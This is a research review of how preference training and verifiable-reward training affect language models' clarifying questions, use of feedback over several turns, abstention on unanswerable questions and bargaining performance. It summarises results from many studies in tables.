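Many benchmarks have the same bias. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) used a language model to look for underspecified questions in common question-answering tests and found that they made up about 16% of TriviaQA and over half of FRAMES. These tests compare the reply with a fixed answer, so a model that asks "which championship?" gets no credit.

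### Does preference training reduce questions?

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) compared models at different stages of training. They counted three kinds of grounding acts, which are things people say to make sure they understand each other. The three were clarifying questions ("do you mean...?"), follow-up questions that seek more information, and acknowledgements such as "I see".

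They took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. At each turn by the supporter, teacher or fundraiser, a model read the real conversation so far and wrote its own next message. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts in the human and model messages. In emotional support, GPT-3.5 asked a follow-up question in 10.8% of its messages, compared with 27.9% for the human supporters. It never asked a clarifying question, while the humans did in 3.1% of their messages.

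That gap could have many causes, so the comparison between stages matters more. Shaikh and colleagues tested versions of Llama 7B that other researchers had trained on human feedback data. Some had gone through DPO, the shortcut that needs no separate reward model, and others through PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. The figures are percentages of messages in the emotional support conversations:

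| Writer | Follow-up question | Acknowledgement | Clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 27.9 | 12.9 | 3.1 |
| Base model | 15.6 | 15.3 | 3.0 |
| After instruction tuning | 15.2 | 16.7 | 2.2 |
| Then DPO | 11.2 | 16.1 | 2.1 |
| Then PPO | 12.1 | 14.1 | 2.6 |

Instruction tuning hardly changed how often the model asked follow-up questions, but DPO cut the rate by about a quarter and PPO by a fifth. The supporters wrote about 1,100 messages across 100 conversations of 22 messages each, so the DPO model asked about 44 fewer follow-up questions than the instruction-tuned one, a difference that chance would not easily produce. However, the base model already asked far fewer than the humans, and about three quarters of the final gap existed before any post-training.

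The results for clarifying questions are much weaker. By the same estimate, the instruction-tuned model asked about 25 clarifying questions, the DPO model 23 and the PPO model 28. Shaikh and colleagues report that PPO lowered the rate of grounding acts by 7% on average, but this average includes a 15% rise in clarifying questions. The counts are too small to show whether preference training changed how many clarifying questions the models asked.

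They also trained a model themselves, putting Mistral 7B through instruction tuning and then DPO and saving ten versions along the way in each stage. Here they looked at whether the model used grounding acts in the same places as the human, which they measured with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

$p_o$ is the share of messages on which model and human agree about using an act, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa showed no trend during instruction tuning, but fell for all three acts as DPO training continued. The DPO model asked clarifying questions in 0.9% of its messages, compared with 0.5% for the instruction-tuned version. If anything, it asked more often, but its timing matched humans less well. Agreement between humans was also limited, with a kappa of only 0.36 for follow-up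 questions when pairs of counsellors wrote the next message independently.

The preference data may help explain the drop in follow-up questions. In UltraFeedback, the synthetic data set that supplied the preferences for Mistral, 13.8% of preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. Raters may have marked replies down for containing questions. But the count includes every kind of question, even rhetorical ones in essays, and raters may have preferred those replies for other reasons.

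### Scoring a question by its outcome

If the problem is that raters don't see what a clarifying question leads to, showing them the outcome should help. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) tested this in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, using ambiguous factual questions, such as one about football that could refer to different sports.

They first taught three small base models to write clarifying questions by imitation. Each model then wrote six candidate clarifying questions for every factual question, and DPO trained it towards the better ones. In one version, an existing reward model ranked the candidates. Its training data consisted of 3.8 million preferences between single replies. In the other version, simulated users with different interpretations answered each candidate, a model gave its final answer to each user, and the candidate's rank depended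 on how many of those answers were right. The table gives F1 scores, which here measure how well the final answers match the ones that the different users expected:

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Asks, imitation only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Asks, ranked by single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Asks, ranked by outcome | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

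On average, using the single-turn reward model improved on imitation by less than one point, while ranking by outcome improved on it by almost six. So a reward model trained on single replies was poor at recognising useful questions. But this experiment only compared questions with other questions, and the models in the last three rows always asked, so it doesn't show whether single-turn rewards teach a model to answer instead of asking.

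Besides foresight, the outcome labels had the advantage of depending on the correct answers, which the reward model never saw. Hints from the simulated user may also have contributed. Asking and ranking by outcome raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3 even on unambiguous questions, where there should be little to clarify. The simulated user had access to the intended answer, and Zhang and colleagues discarded only the replies that contained it.

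In a separate experiment, the model could either ask or answer. The labels favoured whichever choice satisfied more simulated users, with ties going to the direct answer. Training on these labels raised the share of cases in which the model asked from 12% to 56% for Llama 2, from 40% to 57% for Llama 3 and from 43% to 61% for Gemma. F1 rose by one to four points. Labels that take later turns into account can therefore make a model ask much more, even when ties favour answering. However, Zhang and colleagues didn't train a matching model with single-turn labels for this choice, which would have provided the best test of the explanation.

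The models also did not become good at knowing when to ask. Llama 2's decisions about whether to ask matched human judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time. Asking equally often but at random would have matched them 52.1% of the time.

Imitation training can also use examples in which the reply is a question. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) does this for unclear programming tasks, keeping the ordinary instruction-tuning loss. Such examples may not be enough, though. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025), imitating synthetic conversations lowered Qwen-2.5's score on a writing task from 0.50 to 0.46, while reinforcement learning that rewarded useful questions raised it to 0.65. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) rewards questions by how much they improve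 the result over several turns of an image request, and reports that the skill carries over to human users. These gains support the weak form of the thesis, that ordinary training leaves the skill undeveloped, but they don't show that ordinary training damaged it.

### Base and aligned models in repeated games

The largest comparison of models before and after post-training uses strategic games. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested 120 pairs of open models on how well each model predicted about 10,000 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and two repeated games with fixed payoffs. Each pair had a base model and an "aligned" version, which had usually gone through instruction tuning and then RLHF or DPO.

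The models predicted people's choices in games rather than playing themselves. In the bargaining game, for instance, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value each round. The researchers gave the model the game up to the point where a person had to accept or reject an offer, and recorded the probability it assigned to each choice. In each pair of models, the one whose probabilities correlated more strongly with people's actual choices counted as better.

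| Decisions to predict | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-round games, all rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Round 1 only (three game types) | 88 | 130 |
| Round 2 onwards (same three) | 169 | 13 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Aligned models predicted people's behaviour in games better than base models when there was no history to take into account, but much worse when there was. Shapira and colleagues think that post-training pulls predictions towards how people ought to behave. People play roughly as game theory prescribes in a single round, but over many rounds they return favours and take revenge. Consistent with this, aligned models' predictions in the one-shot games correlated more closely with the game-theoretic equilibrium than base models' predictions did (0.41 against 0.28).

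Base models still beat their aligned versions about five to one when both got identical prompts, so the prompt format doesn't explain the result. Explicitly asking the aligned models to predict what a human would do didn't help them either. The 235 multi-round comparisons aren't fully independent, since 97 involve models from the Qwen family. The experiment also can't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of RLHF, because most aligned models had gone through several training stages.

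This is good evidence that post-training makes a model worse at predicting people, which matters in interaction, but predicting people and playing well are different skills. Suppose people reject any offer below 30% of the money out of pride, but a model predicts that they will accept 20%. When the model makes the offers, this mistake hurts it, because it will offer 20% and get nothing. When it receives offers, the mistake may do no harm, and it may accept 20% and earn more than a proud human would.

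Instruction tuning seems to have helped on a quite different task, in which models had to infer the intent behind a question without asking the user. *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering* (2026) trained base and instruction-tuned versions of three models to do this before answering. The instruction-tuned versions started with higher rewards, learned faster and finished about 2% ahead.

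### A provisional answer may be better

So far the calculation has treated a wrong guess as final. In a chat, the user can correct it, and a draft menu may help a host realise what she wants. Let $k$ be the cost to the user of reading a wrong answer and correcting it, and $q'$ the chance of success after the correction. Guessing first is then worth

$$p + (1-p)(q' - k).$$

With $p = 0.4$, $q' = 0.9$ and $k = 0.2$, guessing first is worth 0.82, slightly more than the 0.80 for asking first. But Laban and colleagues found that models tend to keep building on their wrong guesses. If that lowers $q'$ to 0.6, guessing first is worth only 0.64, so guessing first is better only if the model recovers well from mistakes.

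Users appear to correct language models often in real conversations. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, labelled conversations with OpenAI models from two sources, WildChat and Bing Chat. Users corrected a misunderstanding in about 18% of their messages, compared with 3% in MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues in which a person plays the assistant. In WildChat, the chance that a user had to correct or rephrase something rose from 12% at the start of a conversation to 30% just after a previous correction. The first misunderstanding may not have caused the second, since some requests are harder than others.

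The same work is best known for finding that language models clarify a third as often as humans, in 2% of messages against 6%, but the humans in that comparison are the models' own users. The human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of their messages. The tasks differ too much for a fair comparison, but these figures give no reason to think that human assistants would have asked more. The models differed much more from the human assistants in how often they went beyond what the user had asked for, which they did in 45% of their messages, against 5% for the human assistants.

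*Navigating Rifts* also introduced RIFTS, a test of 1,740 opening messages from real users. Models up to OpenAI's o3-mini, from early 2025, averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from chance. They scored 96% on messages that didn't call for a question and 2% on the rest. But under the test's scoring, the correct response to "What causes tailbone pain?" is a clarifying question, and a list of common causes counts as a failure, though many users would probably be glad to get one.

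Telling a model to ask questions can also make it ask too many. In *Grounding Gaps*, an instruction to ask questions where necessary raised the share of GPT-3.5's messages with follow-up questions from 11% to 42%, 1.5 times the human supporters' rate. But its agreement with the humans on when to ask also improved, with kappa rising from 0.12 to 0.26, so at least some of the extra questions were well placed.

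### Do newer models ask more?

Whether a model asks a clarifying question depends heavily on the prompt, so old and new results are hard to compare. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ambiguous factual questions to models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1. The Claude 3.5 models asked for clarification most often, about 5% of the time. Su and Cardie suggest that rewards for helpful-looking answers cause this reluctance to ask, but they didn't test this, and their prompt told the models to answer directly.

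GPT-4.1 behaved very differently in a test that let it choose whether to ask. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen et al., 2026) gave models ambiguous questions and let them ask a simulated user up to five questions before answering. GPT-4.1 asked 1.2 on average. Each conversation earns one point if the model identifies what the user meant, minus penalties for the model's words and for unhelpful questions, so the score is similar to $q - c$.

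Newer models in this test also asked about one question on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest score, asked 1.4 and identified the user's meaning 84% of the time. Its gain over answering immediately was still less than half that of a reference strategy. K2-Think V2, a reasoning model, asked 4.1 questions, identified the right meaning only 74% of the time and scored −4.2. Its score was low partly because it asked too many questions and partly because of the penalty for its words, which per question was about eleven times that of Llama 4 Scout.

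Agents that do longer jobs ask more readily than the early chat results would suggest. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed details such as a file name or a threshold from tasks and gave the agents a tool for asking a simulated user. These are the percentages of trials in which models from late 2025 used it:

| Model | Tool use (MCP-Atlas) | Office work (TheAgentCompany) | Code repair (SWE-Bench Pro) |
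|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 87 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73 | 48 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 | 79 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63 | 18 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 32 | 0 |

On the MCP-Atlas tasks, being able to ask questions raised the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in three tries by 21 to 32 percentage points. GPT-5.2 asked the most questions and gained the least per question. The models also took some account of how busy the user was. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 trials when its instructions described a user waiting to help, and 124 when they described a busy executive. All these models had been through extensive post-training, so such training doesn't prevent a model from asking. The tests don't show which part of it taught them to ask.

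These rates vary between studies. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used a smaller selection of the same office tasks and found that GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

They also measured how quickly a clarification loses its value by supplying the missing information at set points to agents that couldn't ask for it. Without it, agents succeeded at least once in three tries on 40% of the MCP-Atlas tasks that lacked a clear goal. Supplying it after a tenth of the work raised this to 78%, but supplying it halfway through raised it only to 44%. If we treat these figures as chances of success and keep $c$ at 0.1, an early question is worth 0.68, a halfway question 0.34 and no question 0.40. In the office tasks, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 first asked, on average, 43% and 50% of the way through.

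A well-timed question also helps little if the model then fails to use the reply. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, built a detector that reads a model's internal activity and makes the model ask when information is missing. The detector did nearly as well as one that always triggered a question at the right moment, but across four open models it didn't reliably improve on ordinary replies. Most of the remaining problem was in how the models used the answers they got.

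## Does training on verifiable single problems help in later turns?

Training on single problems with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually helps in later turns, but mostly because the model gets more problems right at the first attempt. It does little to improve how well models use feedback, which they learn much better by practising over several turns. The clearest damage is to how models handle missing information. After training only on problems that had answers, small models almost never responded that a question couldn't be answered.

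### First attempts and second chances

Suppose a model gets several attempts at each problem, with some feedback after every wrong answer. Let $a$ be the share of problems it solves at the first attempt, and $r$ the share of the remaining problems that it solves later. The share it solves in total is

$$S = a + (1-a)\,r.$$

Training on single problems directly affects $a$. The strong form of the thesis predicts that this training also makes the model worse at responding to feedback, while the weak form predicts only that it doesn't improve that skill.

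$r$ can fall without any damage to the model. For example, a model might solve 40 of 100 problems on the first attempt, solve 30 after a hint and fail the other 30, so $r$ is 30 out of 60, or 50%. If training then teaches it to solve 20 of the hint problems on the first attempt, $r$ falls to 10 out of 40, or 25%, although the model uses hints exactly as well as before. A fall in $S$ is much better evidence of damage.

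### Learning from a teacher's hints

In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) compared training on single problems with training on whole tutoring sessions. They turned ordinary mathematics problems into conversations between a teacher and a student, which is the model in training. The student proposes a solution, and a program checks the answer. If the answer is wrong, the teacher gives a hint and the student tries again. The student earns a reward of 1 if it gets the right answer before the turns run out, and 0 otherwise.

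The teacher can be a copy of the same model. It can help because it sees the correct solution or, for code, the results of unit tests. Its instructions forbid it to reveal the answer. In a check of conversations with several Gemini and GPT models, it revealed the answer about 0.3% of the time.

The first experiment used Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model that answers without long reasoning, and olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. One copy of the model learned to imitate worked solutions, another was trained with ordinary single-turn RLVR, and a third practised with the teacher. On 500 new problems, all three improved by similar amounts at the first attempt, but the copy that had practised with the teacher gained a growing lead over the other two as the hints came in.

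Klissarov and colleagues then tested the mathematics-trained models on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, with a teacher that could see the test results. Single-turn RLVR barely improved on the original Gemma, while practice with the teacher raised scores in the later turns. They published the turn-by-turn scores only as curves.

A model that reasons at length might not need such practice, since it already checks and revises its work before answering, though the reasoning models in Laban and colleagues' sharded conversations lost about as much accuracy as the others. Klissarov and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model from 2025. They gave it further training on difficult mathematics, then had it work with a teacher on three other kinds of problem:

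| Task | Released model | After single-turn RL | After multi-turn RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |
| Average | 31.9 | 31.9 | 38.9 |

Single-turn RL barely changed the three scores, while multi-turn RL raised all of them, though two thirds of its total gain came from the language puzzles. On HardMath2, a test of advanced applied mathematics, single-turn RL helped slightly, and multi-turn RL brought Flash's score close to that of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

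The same models also did ten interactive tasks without a teacher, including poker, Wordle, twenty questions and finding out a user's preferences. The published task scores average 48.8 for the released model, 48.3 after single-turn RL and 53.5 after multi-turn RL. The averages printed in the paper are about two points lower, with almost the same differences between models. Although the average barely changed after single-turn RL, the score rose from 18 to 32 on a circuit-decoding task and fell from 21 to 12 on code editing and from 53 to 45 on a word-grouping puzzle. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

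This is good evidence for the weak form. More single-turn training left interactive scores roughly unchanged, while practice in conversation raised them, even on tasks quite unlike the tutoring sessions. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because tutoring also gives the student extra attempts and hints based on the correct solution.

The experiment is less informative about the strong form because the released Gemini 2.5 Flash had already been through extensive post-training, so any damage from that stage would be present in all three columns. In one example, the released model gave the same wrong formula three times despite precise corrections, but there is no evidence on whether an earlier version would have done better.

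### Repeating the same wrong answer

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, argue that single-turn RL harms performance in later turns. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on single-turn mathematics problems, then tested it with only a message such as "try again" as feedback after each wrong answer. On about 70% of the problems it got wrong five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer every time.

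They also compared released models before and after RL, measuring the percentage of answers that the model had not already given:

| RL algorithm | Model size | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 32B | 78.0 | 65.7 |
| PPO | 7B | 57.6 | 51.7 |
| Dr. GRPO | 1.5B | 38.0 | 15.4 |
| GRPO | 0.5B | 34.0 | 24.3 |

Models repeated themselves more after RL in all four cases. But the starting model was always a base model, which may vary its answers simply because it is uncertain how to respond. Varying the answers helps only if some of the later attempts succeed.

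Liu and colleagues explain the repetition by the way RL concentrates probability on a few answers. If a model draws each answer $y$ from the same distribution $q$ at every turn, the chance that two answers match is

$$\sum_y q(y)^2 \;\ge\; e^{-H(q)},$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. RL tends to lower entropy, which raises the minimum rate of repetition. For instance, a model that gives its favourite answer 93% of the time, whatever the user says, will give it five times running in 70% of cases.

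However, the derivation assumes that the model ignores the feedback. It therefore explains how RL could increase repetition in a model that already ignored feedback, but gives no reason to think that RL taught the model to do so.

Success rates are a more direct test. The table gives the percentage of problems solved within five attempts on mathematics problems like those in training and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. All the models had been through instruction tuning before this training:

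| Model | Maths: before | Single-turn RL | Multi-turn RL | MMLU: before | Single-turn RL | Multi-turn RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10.9 | 74.8 | 83.6 | 52.3 | 43.8 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 52.3 | 79.7 | 88.5 | 75.2 | 66.8 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.4 | 85.1 | 93.0 | 72.3 | 73.4 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.3 | 53.9 | 64.8 | 3.9 | 57.8 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.8 | 86.7 | 92.2 | 65.6 | 71.1 | 82.8 |

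Across nine tests and five models, single-turn RL on mathematics raised the success rate $S$ in 37 of 45 cases, lowered it in seven and left it unchanged in one. How much of the improvement came from using feedback is uncertain, partly because Liu and colleagues describe their single-turn baseline as making five independent attempts but label these results as five-turn success rates.

The seven falls are the best evidence for the strong form here, because all of them were on multiple-choice tests, where repeating an answer is especially harmful. With four options and five attempts, a model that never repeats itself will always find the right answer. Even random guessing succeeds $1 - (3/4)^5$, or 76%, of the time.

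But some of this weakness was there before single-turn RL. Qwen2.5 3B solved only 52% of the questions in GPQA, a science test that normally has four options, and single-turn RL lowered this to 50%. A score so far below random guessing over repeated attempts means the model was already repeating wrong options or failing to give valid answers.

Liu and colleagues trained models over five turns, replying "try again" after each mistake. This improved on single-turn RL by 5 to 11 points in mathematics and by 7 to 18 points on MMLU, though on MMLU the model may have learned little more than to pick another option. They also tried a reward that shrank with each turn and included a penalty for repeated answers. During this training, the share of new answers rose from 80% to over 90%.

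### Instructions that arrive later

Single-turn training carries over better when the later turn contains a clear new instruction. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) used RLVR to teach models to obey constraints that a program can check, such as a maximum number of sentences. In the single-turn version, one message contains both the task and the constraint. In the multi-turn version, the conversation already contains the user's task and a reply, and the user then asks for a rewrite that obeys a constraint.

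They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on single-turn examples, multi-turn examples or a mixture. These are the percentages of constraints it obeyed, for types that appeared in training (IFEval) and new types (IFBench):

| Training examples | One message, familiar | One message, new | Rewrite, familiar | Rewrite, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 89.1 | 45.9 | 85.2 | 71.7 |
| Multi-turn | 81.5 | 34.7 | 90.2 | 68.6 |
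| Mixture | 86.6 | 54.8 | 89.5 | 72.9 |

On rewrites with familiar constraints, multi-turn training scored five points higher than single-turn training. With new constraints, single-turn training scored slightly higher, 71.7 to 68.6, but that is a difference of only about nine of the 300 prompts and could be chance. Multi-turn training was clearly worse when the constraints came in a single message, and a mixture of the two was the best overall choice.

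Training on multi-turn examples thus doesn't guarantee better multi-turn performance. These examples were also still one-step problems, because the prompt included the earlier reply and the conversation ended with the rewrite. The comparison lacks rewrite scores for the model before training, so it can't show whether single-turn RLVR raised or lowered them. But it gives no sign that single-turn RLVR leaves a model unable to follow instructions in a later turn.

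### Does RLVR make a worse conversation partner?

Comparisons between RLVR and RLHF usually differ in both the prompts and the reward. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, separated the two. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with the same algorithm (PPO) and 5,000 prompts each time, varying where the prompts came from and whether an answer checker or a reward model scored the replies. The general questions in the table came mostly from science and engineering:

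| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| General questions | Answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| General questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

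Training on chat prompts with a reward model raised mathematics and coding scores almost as much as RLVR on mathematics did. RLVR raised chat scores well above the base model's, but they levelled off far below those from chat training. More data does not seem to help, since another model trained on 230,000 checkable questions scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0 on Arena-Hard. Yin and colleagues found the same pattern with an 8-billion-parameter model, and the ranking held when a different judge scored the replies.

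In AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a judge model compares a model's reply to a single prompt with a reference model's reply. The results therefore show that RLVR produces less appealing first replies than RLHF, but they do not measure performance in later turns. They are also consistent with Bhaskar and colleagues' finding that mathematics-trained models chat worse than ordinary instruction-tuned ones, because training here started from a base model with almost no chat skill to lose.

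Yin and colleagues tested whether RLVR damages a model that can already chat by applying it after chat training. RLVR on mathematics lowered the model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 61.2 to 52.2, but its Arena-Hard score rose slightly, from 79.4 to 80.2. When they used general questions instead of mathematics, both scores fell by less than a point.

A narrow reward can do more harm. When Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded a version of the open model Tülu 3 8B only for obeying constraints, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In one case, a model that had to solve a problem about a flower shop while using certain words just kept repeating those words. Adding a reward model's score to the constraint check raised the AlpacaEval 2 score to 31.6 but lost most of the gain on new constraints. These tests, too, cover only single replies.

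### Noticing that information is missing

A model has to recognize that it can't answer yet before it can ask a useful question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests this with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One gives a drug dose per kilogram and asks how much a dog should get, without giving the dog's weight. The model counts as abstaining if it asks for the weight, points out that the weight is missing or says it doesn't know.

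Kirichenko and colleagues report that reasoning training lowers abstention by 24% on average, based on falls of 20 and 28 percentage points in two models. DeepSeek R1 Distill abstained on 46% of unanswerable questions, compared with 66% for the Llama model it was built on, and s1.1 abstained on 43%, compared with 71% for its Qwen counterpart.

But both models learned to reason by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning, which is instruction tuning rather than RLVR. The testing method may also have contributed, because Kirichenko and colleagues inserted "Final Answer:" after s1.1's reasoning, which prompts the model for a definite answer.

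Tülu 3 gives a cleaner comparison because its developers released a copy of the model after each training stage. These are the percentages of unanswerable questions on which it abstained:

| Stage | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44 | 49 |
| After instruction tuning | 43 | 57 |
| Then DPO | 53 | 67 |
| Then RLVR | 51 | 66 |

RLVR lowered abstention by only one or two points, far less than DPO had raised it. On questions with missing context, such as the one about the dog, abstention had already fallen sharply during instruction tuning. Tülu's training data included examples from one of the benchmark's sources, which may have raised its scores in some other categories. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, abstained on 66% of the questions, close to GPT-4o's 69%, so reasoning models aren't necessarily much worse at abstaining.

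Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) present stronger evidence of damage in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition problems and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. All the problems had answers, so that reply never earned a reward, while a guess sometimes did. After training, the models hardly ever said "I don't know", even when a question had no answer.

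In a second version, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions that each model declined to answer:

| Model | Maths: ordinary RL | With 10% unanswerable | Factual: ordinary RL | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 81 | 1 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 | 85 | 9 | 99 |
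| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | 79 | 1 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 | 4 | 16 | 35 |

The change worked for three of the four models and carried over from mathematics to factual questions. Accuracy on answerable mathematics problems fell by at most five points on four tests and by three to ten points on a fifth, which had only 40 of them.

This supports the strong form, but identifies a narrower cause than static training as a whole. Both versions gave the model one problem and scored one reply, yet changing what the reward covered removed most of the damage. Developers could reward abstention in multi-turn training too. The effect may be much smaller in Tülu because its training was more varied, or because the two groups counted abstentions differently. Shi and colleagues rewarded only the phrase "I don't know", whereas Kirichenko and colleagues accepted any clear expression of doubt.

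A model that answers an impossible question may still have detected that it is impossible. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the models' reasoning often included doubts that their final answers omitted. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it.

A model can also end a conversation by saying "I don't know" when asking a question would have led to an answer. Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, used the same kind of teacher as Klissarov and colleagues and trained models only on problems that were complete from the first message. Even so, on tasks that provided the facts over several turns, the trained models made fewer premature attempts and asked for missing information more often. Reinforcement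 learning improved the use of feedback much more than imitating successful conversations did.

To make the model ask even more questions, Cook and colleagues added an imitation stage before the reinforcement learning. They took conversations in which the model had answered wrongly and replaced some of the wrong answers, mostly in the early turns, with questions. The model wrote these questions after seeing the correct solution, so that it would ask for something useful.

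## How do off-the-shelf models bargain, persuade and play dialogue games?

Off-the-shelf models vary widely in how well they deal with a partner who has private goals or information. In a bargaining tournament between five models from 2025, the best buyer captured almost twice the worst buyer's share of the gains. In a 2026 test of dialogue games, scores ranged from 21 to 92 out of 100. The best evidence that skill at working alone doesn't carry over to working with a partner comes from mazes, where nearly all of 32 models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than alone.

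### One negotiation over a price

Suppose a seller won't part with her bicycle for less than $60, and a buyer would pay up to $100. Neither knows the other's limit. Any price between the two limits leaves both better off, and there is $40 of gain, or surplus, to divide. If $s$ is the seller's limit, $b$ the buyer's and $p$ the price they agree on, then

$$\text{buyer's share} = \frac{b-p}{b-s}, \qquad \text{seller's share} = \frac{p-s}{b-s}.$$

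At $80, each gets half.

Now suppose the seller opens at $110 and the two give ground equally, settling halfway between their opening offers. A buyer who opens at $50 pays $80 and gets 50% of the surplus, while one who opens at $80 pays $95 and gets 12.5%. Each extra dollar in the buyer's opening offer raises the price he pays by 50 cents. But a very low offer may make the seller walk away, so the buyer's average share of the surplus is his average share in the deals he closes multiplied by his chance of closing one.

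If the buyer's limit were $50, no price would suit both of them. They should then part without a deal, though neither can be sure at the start that no such price exists.

### A tournament of five models

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had language models play this game over second-hand and Amazon goods. The seller posts a price, and the buyer and seller then take turns for up to ten rounds. Models make and accept offers through tool calls and send ordinary messages separately, so a program can tell a binding offer from talk.

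The study has three measures. Individual rationality is whether a model refuses deals that lose it money. Strategic effectiveness is its share of the surplus in the deals it makes. Efficiency is how often a pair reaches a deal when a worthwhile one exists.

Each of the five models bought from and sold to every model, including a copy of itself, over the same 600 listings. That made 15,000 negotiations. A worthwhile deal was possible for 400 of the listings and impossible for the other 200. The table covers the 400, with figures in per cent averaged over all opponents:

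| Model | Buyer's share | Buyer's deal rate | Seller's share | Seller's deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47 | 98 | 77 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45 | 97 | 73 | 92 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35 | 94 | 50 | 92 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34 | 94 | 58 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 | 86 | 58 | 95 |

Sellers took about 63% of the surplus on average, probably because they name the first price. o3 got the largest share as both seller and buyer and closed the most deals, so bargaining hard did not keep it from reaching agreements.

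As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its limit, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up 55% of its remaining margin per round, more than any other seller. With a limit of $60, it would open at about $182, then drop to $115 and $85. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up only 43% per round, so with the same limit it would go from about $120 to $94 and then $80. Both models earned a large share, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest deal rate of any seller.

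The buyers' opening offers were much more alike, cutting the asking price by between 34% and 40%. Gemini 2.5 Flash stood out for how fast it conceded afterwards, giving up 67% of the remaining gap between its offer and its limit each round, compared with 47% for o3. A buyer with a limit of $100 who opens at $50 would be offering $95 after two concessions at the first rate and $86 at the second. Flash also had the shortest negotiations and walked away from more worthwhile deals than any other buyer, so its concessions did not lead to more agreements.

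These are correlations across five models that differ in many other ways, and Bergemann and colleagues did not make one model open higher or concede more slowly with everything else held fixed. The prompt also coached every model to open aggressively, pace its concessions and calculate its gain before acting. The tournament therefore measured how well models carry out a prescribed strategy, and they might bargain differently if given only a goal.

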